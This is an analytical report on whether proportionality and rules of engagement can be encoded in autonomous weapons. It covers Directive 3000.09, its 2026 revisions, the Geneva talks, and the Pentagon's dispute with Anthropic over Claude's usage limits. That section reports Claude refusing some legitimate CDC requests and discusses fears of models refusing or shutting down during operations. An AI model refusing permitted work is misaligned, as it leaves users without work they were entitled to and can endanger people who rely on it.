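Better surveillance could improve the forecast of harm. The argument against formalizing proportionality concerns the comparison that comes after it:

1. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.
2. The advantage of a strike depends on the wider plan and can change within hours.
3. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded.
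4. States have never agreed how many civilian deaths a given advantage can justify.
5. So no formula can reliably apply the rule.

People can weigh lives against military advantage without a common unit. Governments compare lives with money when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. A commander who approves some strikes and refuses others is also trading lives against advantage, even without writing down a rate. But two commanders' decisions can imply very different rates, and without a common unit, nobody can show which is right. The commanders may also disagree on what to count. In *The Principle of Proportionality*, Geiss describes considerable controversy over how far protecting the attacker's own soldiers counts as a military advantage. In an article on the legal standard, Henderson discusses whether commanders must also count harm that appears only in the long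 term, such as disease after a strike cuts off a town's clean water.

When plans change, software can receive updates and may process them faster than a tired officer. People also act on old information, as the planners at Minab did. But somebody still has to recognize that the change has made a target less valuable and get that information to the weapon. This is feasible for a missile with a ten-minute flight, but much harder for a drone that searches for a day while the enemy jams its radio.

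In 2000, a committee reviewing NATO's bombing campaign during the Kosovo war for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard for judging proportionality. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage and civilian harm differently. In 2003 the tribunal's judges used a slightly different test in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

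Both tests depend on what the attacker could have known before the strike, not on the final death toll. They are also standards for assessing a conclusion, so one could object that it's unclear why the method should matter if a formula gives the answer any reasonable commander would have given. States disagree about whether the law requires a person to make the judgement, but that is a separate question from whether a formula could get the answer right.

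A formula could probably reproduce the answers that commanders agree on, but in close cases its programmer would have no agreed answer to copy. The Galić judges considered the 1993 shelling of a football match in Sarajevo, where about 200 people were present, including many children. They found that an attack on such a crowd would clearly be expected to cause excessive harm, even though a significant number of soldiers were there too. The Kosovo committee expected reasonable commanders to agree in many cases, with room for argument in the close ones.

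States have not agreed on how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) points out that the law leaves "excessive" undefined and that no quota could fit every case, although some military manuals offer maximum ratios. A government can still set a numerical limit for its own forces in its ROE, as the United States did for years. Such a limit can rule out some unlawful strikes, but a strike that falls within it may still be unlawful.

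The argument is therefore strong against a formula meant to replace the legal test, but much weaker against one that only blocks attacks. Such a formula can misjudge some close cases, provided it is strict enough that its mistakes block lawful strikes rather than allow unlawful ones.

### A depot at eight and at ten

Suppose the ROE permit a strike if it is expected to kill at most five civilians. At 08:00 an enemy depot is supplying an assault that will begin that afternoon. A strike is expected to kill four civilians who live next door. By 10:00 the enemy has called off the assault, but the neighbours are still at home.

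The rule permits the strike at both times. The law may forbid it at 10:00, because destroying the depot by then offers much less advantage for the same four deaths. The strike might still be lawful, because the enemy could use the supplies next week, or because the attacker may have had no reasonable way of learning about the change. The rule can't take any of this into account, because its only input is the number of deaths.

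A weighted formula does better. Let D be the expected deaths, w the weight given to each death, v the value of hindering the enemy's plan, and p the chance that the strike would hinder it. The strike goes ahead only if:

p × v ≥ w × D

With invented figures, the formula permits the first strike and refuses the second.

| Input or result | 08:00 | 10:00 | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
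| Expected deaths, D | 4 | 4 | Software, using population tables and recent surveillance |
| Chance of hindering the plan, p | 0.8 | 0.8 | Partly weapons data, partly an analyst's view of the enemy |
| Value of hindering the plan, v | 75 | 20 | A commander who knows what the enemy is planning |
| Weight of one death, w | 10 | 10 | Whoever writes the rule |
| Advantage, p × v | 60 | 16 | Arithmetic |
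| Weighted harm, w × D | 40 | 40 | Arithmetic |
| Result | Strike | Hold fire | Arithmetic |

The formula rules out the second strike only because somebody has lowered v from 75 to 20. If news of the cancelled assault doesn't reach the weapon, it will attack. The result at 08:00 also depends on w. Any weight above 15 would rule out that strike too, so commanders who chose 10 and 20 would get opposite results from the same facts. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor stored this choice in a table of ceilings that somebody also had to fill in.

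Strikes with the same expected number of deaths can carry different risks. Four certain deaths and a 4 percent chance of 100 deaths have the same average, since 0.04 × 100 = 4. Many commanders would treat these strikes differently, especially after Mosul. A programmer could add a rule against small chances of very high death tolls, but would then have to set thresholds for both the probability and the death toll.

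### What experts and officers answered

If officers given the same facts reached similar answers, an engineer could work out w from them. In *Unreliable Protection* (*European Journal of International Law*, 2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested experimentally whether officers do reach similar answers.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli military officers, and 960 members of the US public. Each participant read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each. The researchers then tested whether people in the same group agreed with each other, responded to relevant facts, and resisted biases.

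Unlike the public, experts and officers responded well to relevant facts. They also understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract, but neither group came reasonably close to agreement on how much harm was acceptable. The extent of agreement also differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers.

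Sulitzeanu-Kenan describes the difficulty as setting a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," he told the Institute. The researchers had hoped the experts would help them find it.

The other result, on relevant facts, is more encouraging for anyone trying to write a rule. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics also responded to facts that ought to matter when judging targeted killings. Experts seem to know which facts should raise or lower an answer, even when they disagree about what the answer should be. In the formula above, they would agree that v falls when the enemy cancels the assault, but disagree about w.

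Both experiments used written scenarios, and two scenarios can't represent every kind of attack. Participants faced no time pressure from an enemy and had no staff to consult. Discussion with lawyers and other officers might bring their judgments closer together, though it might also make everyone follow the most senior person. Survey answers may also be a poor guide to wartime policy. The Israeli officers gave cautious answers, but after the October 2023 attacks, according to JURIST, Israeli mid-level commanders received permission to risk up to 20 civilians.

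### Does disagreement favour encoding?

Disagreement among officers arguably makes encoding more attractive. If officers' judgments differ widely, a family's safety depends on who is on duty. A single coded limit would apply equally to similar strikes, and people could debate it before the war and check afterwards whether the weapon had followed it.

But consistency is only valuable if the limit is acceptable. A coded limit that is too permissive produces the same error in every strike, whereas individual officers are sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict.

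Averaging the officers' answers doesn't produce a standard they share, and neither does taking the median. Suppose five officers consider the same target, and the most civilian deaths they would accept are 0, 2, 5, 10 and 40. The average is 11.4, so a weapon programmed with that limit could carry out a strike expected to kill 11 civilians, which four of the five officers would refuse. The median is 5, which would still allow strikes that two of them would reject.

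*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) summarizes a study by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The study found that many disputes about how the law applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) come from older differences in interpretation, which the weapons amplify. It would therefore be unfair to fault only machines for lacking a correct number, since officers don't have one either.

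An officer can, however, explain a particular decision and change it when the circumstances change. Amichai Cohen of the Israel Democracy Institute concludes that armies should concentrate on how they make decisions and how they investigate the harm afterwards. In a follow-up to the experiment, *In Bello Proportionality*, de Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2022) suggest judging proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding. Neither approach gives an engineer a number, but Cohen's would at least show what to record, such as who chose the weight, what they knew and when they last reviewed it.

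The experiment suggests a limited use for encoding. A force could ask a few hundred officers about each type of target, then set the weapon's ceiling at the highest number of deaths that 95 percent of them would accept. The weapon would attack only in cases that nearly all the officers considered acceptable and refer the rest to a person. For many targets the ceiling would probably be zero or close to it. The ceiling would still depend on which officers the force asked, and allies might want to ask different ones.

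### A ceiling set in advance

Under this middle course, a person sets the limit on expected civilian harm before the mission, and the force uses the weapon only where civilians are unlikely to be present. If the expected harm to civilians and their property is zero, it can't be excessive, so the lack of a standard for weighing it against military advantage doesn't matter. The remaining task is to keep the weapon away from civilians.

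The ICRC recommends limits of this kind, including on the duration and area of an attack, and would restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy*, by Persi Paoli and colleagues, offers states 43 scenarios for testing such limits. The scenarios are set on land, at sea and in the air, and cover both wars between states and conflicts involving armed groups. Each has a list of legal questions without answers, so that states can apply their own doctrine and ROE.

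The missions below are invented, but they follow the compendium's division by setting and type of conflict. In each, the commander has set a limit of zero civilian deaths.

| Mission | Where the ceiling works | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| At sea, war between states: a drone attacks warships for two hours, far from shipping lanes | Few civilians are likely to enter, and a patrol can check the area first | A ferry changes course, or a warship is carrying rescued civilians |
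| On land, war between states: munitions attack tanks in an evacuated strip along the front | The area was empty at the last survey, and tanks are fairly distinctive | Residents return to feed their animals, or a tank is parked beside a pumping station that supplies a town |
| Over a town, conflict with an armed group: a drone attacks trucks carrying heavy weapons | A truck leaves the town and stops on open ground | Civilians are nearly always close by, so the drone either holds fire or needs a higher ceiling |

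At sea, the ceiling does most of its work through the choice of place. The drone doesn't have to weigh anything if the area stays empty, and two hours leaves little time for that to change. A simple model shows how much the time limit matters. If civilians enter an area at random, on average once every 20 hours, the chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20):

- In 1 hour, about 5 percent.
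- In 6 hours, about 26 percent.
- In 24 hours, about 70 percent.

An arrival doesn't mean the weapon will harm anyone, but the commander can no longer rely on the area being empty. In the evacuated strip, repeating the survey every few hours would help more than a more elaborate formula. The pumping station is harder, because a strike could leave thousands without water even if nobody was near the tank. A ceiling that counts only people would permit that strike, so the commander would also need an exclusion zone around the station.

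The commander also has to decide whether the ceiling applies to each munition or to the whole mission. If 50 munitions each have a ceiling of two deaths, the force could accept up to 100 expected deaths without breaking the rule. A limit for the whole mission would prevent this, and a counter could enforce it if the munitions shared their estimates. But the counter would add up predicted deaths, so an unexpected explosion like the one in Mosul could still kill more people on the first strike than any of these limits allows.

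The original problem returns if the ceiling is above zero. A ceiling of five for every target would apply equally to a single truck and a headquarters. Separate ceilings for each type of target would be better, but they fix a target's value before anyone knows what it will be doing. For the depot, the commander could have the authority to attack expire at 09:00 unless somebody renewed it. The weapon could apply that rule with a clock, even without a data link, and the rule would have stopped it from attacking at 10:00.

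The enemy in the town can also adapt. A group that learns the drone won't fire near civilians can park its trucks beside apartment blocks. This is unlawful but effective. If the force raises its casualty ceiling to five in response, the group can move to a busier street. The commander then has to decide whether destroying one truck is worth the lives of the people living above it, and may decide differently about the next one.

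## The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

A time limit or a ceiling on civilian deaths protects people only if engineers have built a weapon that can keep to it. The main US policy on building and using autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023 with the current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, not a law, and it doesn't ban any type of weapon. It sets standards for design, testing and training, and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before engineers develop them and again before troops use them.

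### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Autonomous weapons select their own targets once activated. They include operator-supervised weapons, whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

On its own, a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, determine when to fire and home in. Some missiles that lock on only after launch also belong in this category, although nobody has confirmed what the seeker has detected when it switches on. Crews must use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in view, since they can't select it on a screen as they would with other weapons.

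The category also depends on what counts as a group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group that an operator may select, but "any tank of this model" is a type of target, so a weapon sent to find any such tank is autonomous.

The directive is best known for requiring that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each attack, since the directive also sets out how autonomous weapons can enter service. Reviewers look for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon", so a commander could exercise it by choosing the area, the hours and the target profile before launch.

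The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

### Limits that the weapon must keep

Several of the directive's design standards amount to encoded constraints. The clearest concerns area and time. In plain words:

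*If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the area, time and other limits that its commander and operator intend, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator.*

Suppose a loitering munition is authorized to attack until 06:00. It finds a tank at 05:58 but needs three minutes to reach it. It must break off or contact the operator, and if the enemy has jammed its data link, it can only break off. Engineers can test this rule easily. But the rule only keeps the weapon within the limits its commander intended, so it doesn't guard against a commander allowing too large an area or too long a search.

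The Department of Defense also requires tests in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practical countermeasures. A system that recognizes tanks on a test range would also have to recognize them despite decoys, jamming and an opponent who changes tactics after the first attack. Officials must also plan to monitor the weapon in service, because the original tests may no longer predict its performance if its surroundings or input data change, for example when a sea area fills with fishing boats.

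Some of the requirements seem written with the 2003 Patriot shootings in mind. After a weapon's initial operational tests, testers must look for new operating states, such as a new combination of mode and launcher status, and run extra tests on them. The Army's order to keep Patriot launchers on standby produced a combination in which "ready" led straight to a launch. But the order changed how crews used the system, not the system itself, so it's unclear whether the provision would have required new tests.

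The directive defines failure broadly, to include coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and situations nobody anticipated. The delayed friend-or-foe replies on USS Gettysburg and the misread altitude on USS Vincennes would therefore both be failures of the weapon system, and the Navy couldn't exclude the second by blaming the sailor. The directive adds that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". Officials have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the directive gives no figure.

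### Where the rules of engagement come in

Under the directive, the people who authorize, direct or operate the weapon must follow the ROE. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to follow the ROE that apply or can reasonably be expected to apply. The directive does not require the weapon to store the ROE or check an attack against them, as Ronald Arkin's ethical governor would.

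The Department of Defense also uses ROE to define an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition includes unacceptable collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. A drone strike that hits the intended truck but kills more bystanders than the ROE permit is therefore an unintended engagement.

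The definition works less well when people intend to attack the object but are wrong about what it is. The captain of the Vincennes meant to shoot down that aircraft but not an airliner, and the officers who approved the strike at Minab meant to hit that building but not a school. These count as unintended engagements only if "intend" refers to what people believed the object was, rather than to the object itself. That reading is more useful, because the other would leave out many of the worst mistakes.

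Before a weapon enters service, reviewers must confirm that programmers can change it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The same ability would help them keep up with changes to the ROE, although the requirement has a narrower purpose. The directive doesn't specify who may change a limit during a mission.

### Two approvals and a waiver

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

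At the development stage, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps to the intended area and time, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require test results, adequate training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and a completed legal review.

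Approval covers only the weapon and uses that the officials reviewed. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially, it needs both reviews again. A drone approved to hunt ships on the open sea would need new reviews before it could hunt them in a harbour. This requirement is one of the directive's best features, because a classifier's share of wrong targets depends heavily on where a force uses it. But somebody has to decide which changes are substantial, and a gradual increase in civilian traffic would be easy to overlook.

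The directive exempts four groups from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use
- supervised weapons that protect bases or vehicles with people inside against sudden or mass attacks, if they target only materiel, meaning equipment such as missiles, aircraft and vehicles
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
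- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against materiel, such as jamming a radar

Operator-supervised weapons for local defence are exempt from the directive's senior review, but they still need testing and a legal review, and must still allow for human judgement. The exemption makes sense for a ship facing a salvo of missiles. But it relies on supervision, and Patriot crews in 2003 had a minute or less and little independent information with which to supervise their system. The weapons that leave operators the least time can therefore be exempt from the review of whether those operators can exercise judgement.

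In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. A waiver removes only the senior review and its checklist. The services would still have to test the weapon, design it to allow for human judgement and get a legal review, but three senior officials would no longer have to verify that they had.

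### Aegis, loitering munitions and a tank hunter

The directive includes a flowchart to determine whether a weapon needs the senior review. The table applies it to five cases. The last two are invented. The Harpy is an Israeli weapon, so its result shows what would happen if the US military wanted to field something similar.

| Weapon and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis in its fully automatic mode, defending a crewed ship against missiles | Operator-supervised | No, local defence is exempt |
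| Early Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that follows a target its operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone that can attack only the six tanks an operator has selected from an image | Semi-autonomous | No |

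Aegis qualifies for the exemption because it protects people on board, targets materiel and lets the crew intervene. A crewed fighter is also materiel, so the exemption applies whether or not the target has a pilot. The Navy would need the review to use the automatic mode against aircraft that threatened nobody.

The Switchblade and the Harpy are both called loitering munitions, but that name doesn't indicate whether a person or the weapon selects the specific target. Just Security notes that the Switchblade could keep pursuing its target after losing its data link, though a person had already selected that target. The Harpy's operators choose an area and a type of target, and the weapon selects the individual radar.

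Other drones could fall into either category. The Altius, made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. Under the directive, the category depends on whether the weapon has a mode *intended* for autonomous use. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption. But if only a software setting or a line in a manual requires the operator's decision, a unit under pressure could remove that step in seconds.

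The hypothetical tank-hunting weapons differ by even less. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it's unclear whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the six tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That circle may contain other tanks, including friendly ones. The drones are still attacking the targets the operator chose if they can recognize the original six. If they can recognize only the tank model, they are searching for a type of target, which makes them autonomous under the directive. It would help if the operator's selection expired after a short time, and the drones could enforce that limit with a clock.

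### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The central standard on human judgement is the same in both versions. The 2023 text added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a working group to support reviewers, and the flowchart. Other changes affected which weapons need a review and what safeguards apply:

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt local defence | Supervised defence of crewed bases and onboard defence of crewed platforms, but not against human targets | Materiel targets only, and the weapon may be away from the base or vehicle it protects |
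| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No separate exemption | Exempt if supervised and aimed at materiel |
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select new targets by itself | No separate rule |
| Urgent waiver | Could not remove the legal review | Can remove the senior officials' check of the legal review, though the services must still conduct one |

The first change matters for a ship like Gettysburg, which was defending an aircraft carrier as well as itself. Dropping the rule on lost communications may matter less than it seems, since a weapon intended to select new targets when its link fails would not meet the definition of semi-autonomous. But engineers now have to infer from that definition a requirement they could read directly in the old rule.

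Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argued that the 2023 version fell well short of what was needed. It prefers "meaningful human control" to the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and objected that the policy covers only the Pentagon and so doesn't bind agencies such as the CIA. These criticisms describe the text accurately. A defense secretary can also rewrite a directive without the approval of Congress or other countries.

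Officials defend the flexible wording by arguing that one level of control can't suit every weapon. Requiring approval of every shot could leave a ship defenceless against a salvo but would hinder a planned strike on a building very little. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the automation-bias experiments, headed the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive and presented the new version mainly as a clarification of a policy that outsiders had misread as a ban.

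The defence justifies requiring different levels of human judgement for different weapons, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon couldn't publish some of those levels, such as the minimum time an operator needs to review a target in a city. Without examples of what reviewers have approved and rejected, outsiders can't tell whether the standard has ever led them to reject a weapon.

### Revisions in 2026

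President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also required a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have been published by early December.

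Just Security proposed in July that the Pentagon clarify the directive's definitions rather than start again. It called for a more precise definition of "specific target group", to settle cases like the scattered tanks, and for the directive to address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps before anyone fires, as well as networks that spread autonomy across many linked systems. The current text excludes systems that are not weapons, so software like Maven may influence hundreds of strikes without being covered. Clearer definitions would help determine which weapons need a review, but they wouldn't settle how much judgement is appropriate.

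The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write the directive's human-judgement standard and review process into law. The bill would require weapons to allow human supervision, provide ways to intervene or end an attack, and record how they selected targets. The full Congress would have to pass it before it could take effect.

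The Senate draft would also require the systems themselves to comply with ROE and international law, whereas the directive requires people to follow ROE. Read literally, the draft's requirement would be much harder to engineer, because it would include proportionality. A court or the Pentagon might instead read it as applying to the weapon and its commander together. The supervision requirement could be just as demanding for a drone that loses its data link, since nobody could then intervene.

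Another provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be one of the most useful parts of the bill. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait. The bill would also give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, while the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

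Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing for speed. In a November memo on weapons that shoot down drones, he wrote that protection "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Officials had to record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The article mentions no waiver of Directive 3000.09, and supervised weapons that defend crewed bases against drones wouldn't need one. Recording the risk of delay is reasonable if officials also record the risk of firing too soon, such as hitting a friendly aircraft.

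Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. By 2 December, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Britain and Australia

Britain's 2022 defence AI policy opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. Like the American standard, it allows people to exercise control before an attack and doesn't require them to approve every shot. "Meaningful" sounds stricter than the American wording, but "context-appropriate" allows most of the same flexibility.

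In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described its approach as a system of control that starts with law and design, continues through testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures, and ends with an evaluation after the weapon is used. This system depends less than the American directive on one decision by senior officials and more on ordinary military controls. These controls can still fail together if they all rely on the same test data.

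Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires a legal review of new weapons. The directive requires such reviews in the United States too.

Britain also plans to have a "digital targeting web" in place in 2027, linking sensors, commanders and weapons so that one service can quickly strike using another's information. Like Maven in Iran, such a network raises questions such as how old the information is and how long a reviewer has to check it. A policy that only limits what a weapon does after launch would not address them.

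### Anthropic's contract limits

A company that supplies AI may also want limits on its use. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company had set the limits because of how the models behave, not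 to second-guess the military's expertise. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its values.

Hegseth objected to a supplier having any veto over military decisions. The Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the company's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to seek an exception.

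On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in April that the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract.

The courts have since split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier but not to punish the company this way. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block uses the department considered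 authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also cited the danger of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

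### Can a supplier set the limits?

Anthropic's restriction was not encoded in the software. Lin found that the company could not enforce it technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or shut down a deployed model. On those findings, the software would not have stopped a commander who broke the terms. This weakens the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation, but not the majority's concern about how it might design a future model.

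Limits that a supplier trains into a model can interfere with legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the versions for national security users are different. But a refusal that would only inconvenience an office worker could endanger a ship under attack.

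Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". This objection is strong against a company approving exceptions during a battle, because ROE come from authorities who answer to a government, and a company executive has no place in that chain. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agree on before the sale, because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy something else.

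Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to use weapons in a way that fits their design and testing, so the officials reviewing a weapon also need to know if the maker of a component has warned that it isn't reliable enough to select targets. They can then test the claim and might find that the maker was too cautious, but testing can't settle whether a company should help build such weapons at all.

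The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an emergency, but the waiver doesn't remove the limits in a supplier's contract. Anthropic's supporters could see this as a useful second barrier, while the Pentagon could see it as a private company overriding an elected government's decision about an emergency.

Commanders need to know about any limits the supplier has trained into the model, whatever limits the two sides agree on. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model by giving it prompts that resemble real tasks and comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests can reveal a refusal only if someone tries a prompt that triggers it.

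## The Geneva talks and the question of what the law requires of humans

Under the Pentagon's directive, a commander can exercise judgement by setting a weapon's area and hours of operation and its target profile before launch. States disagree about whether this satisfies international humanitarian law (IHL). They have argued about it in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on a text about autonomous weapons. In November the treaty's 128 parties gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

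### Two readings of the same duties

Both sides accept that IHL binds people, not machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) builds its argument on this:

1. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions fall on the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack.
2. Those people must meet the duties for each attack.
3. Whether an attack is lawful depends on its circumstances, such as who is near the target and what destroying it would achieve.
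4. People who activate an autonomous weapon don't know exactly what it will strike, where or when.
5. So unless tight limits make the circumstances predictable, nobody has made the assessment the law requires.

The United States and some other countries reply that the commander who activates the weapon is the person who decides on the attack. The legal test is what that commander could reasonably expect at the time, and commanders have never known everything their weapons would do. An artillery crew can't call back a shell if a bus turns into the road. On this view, one judgement at activation can cover every strike that follows if the weapon's effects are foreseeable and limited.

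Much of the dispute is about what counts as one attack. If the launch is the attack, one assessment may be enough, but if every strike is an attack, the commander's assessment has to be specific enough to cover each of them. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which fits either reading. But Article 51(5)(a) forbids bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. A commander who made one assessment for a whole town and sent a weapon to hit every rocket launcher in it would risk breaking that rule.

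The duty to cancel an unlawful attack is also open to both readings, because Article 57 doesn't specify who has to notice that the facts have changed. Software could detect that a bus has arrived, but it is much less likely to have information that the enemy unit agreed to surrender an hour ago, unless someone can send it.

The law on mines supports the American position, because it has long allowed soldiers to lay a weapon that somebody else sets off weeks later. But states also wrote special rules for mines, which suggests they didn't think the judgement of the person laying them was enough. The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 requires an encoded constraint with numerical limits that engineers can test. At least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

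### Ten minutes and ten days

Suppose a commander sends a drone to find and attack mobile rocket launchers in an area of countryside. As in the earlier model, civilians enter the area at random, on average once every 20 hours. A patrol has just confirmed that no civilians are there. The drone flies at 150 kilometres an hour.

| | Launched for ten minutes | Launched for ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that civilians enter during the mission | 0.8 percent | Almost certain, with about 12 groups expected |
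| Distance the drone can search | 25 km | 36,000 km |
| The commander's knowledge of the enemy's plans | Probably still correct at the end | Possibly wrong after the first day |
| Need to cancel after launch | Unlikely to arise | Likely to arise, and hard to meet if the enemy jams the link |

The ten-minute mission should satisfy both sides. The ICRC doesn't demand that a person approve every shot, and here the commander has checked the circumstances, which have little time to change. The law would still require a classifier good enough to tell a launcher from a lorry.

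The ten-day mission should fail on both views if the commander makes no further checks. The American reply depends on foreseeable effects, and nobody can foresee where a dozen groups of civilians will be next week. A commander who still relied on the patrol's report on the tenth day would be using outdated information, much like the planners who approved the strike on the school in Minab.

The two sides would disagree more about missions between these extremes, and about long missions in places where little changes. A weapon that operates for ten days and attacks only submarines in a closed war zone may have predictable effects throughout. The American reply would probably allow it if the zone really was closed, whereas the ICRC would ask how anyone could still cancel an attack on a submarine that had surfaced to surrender.

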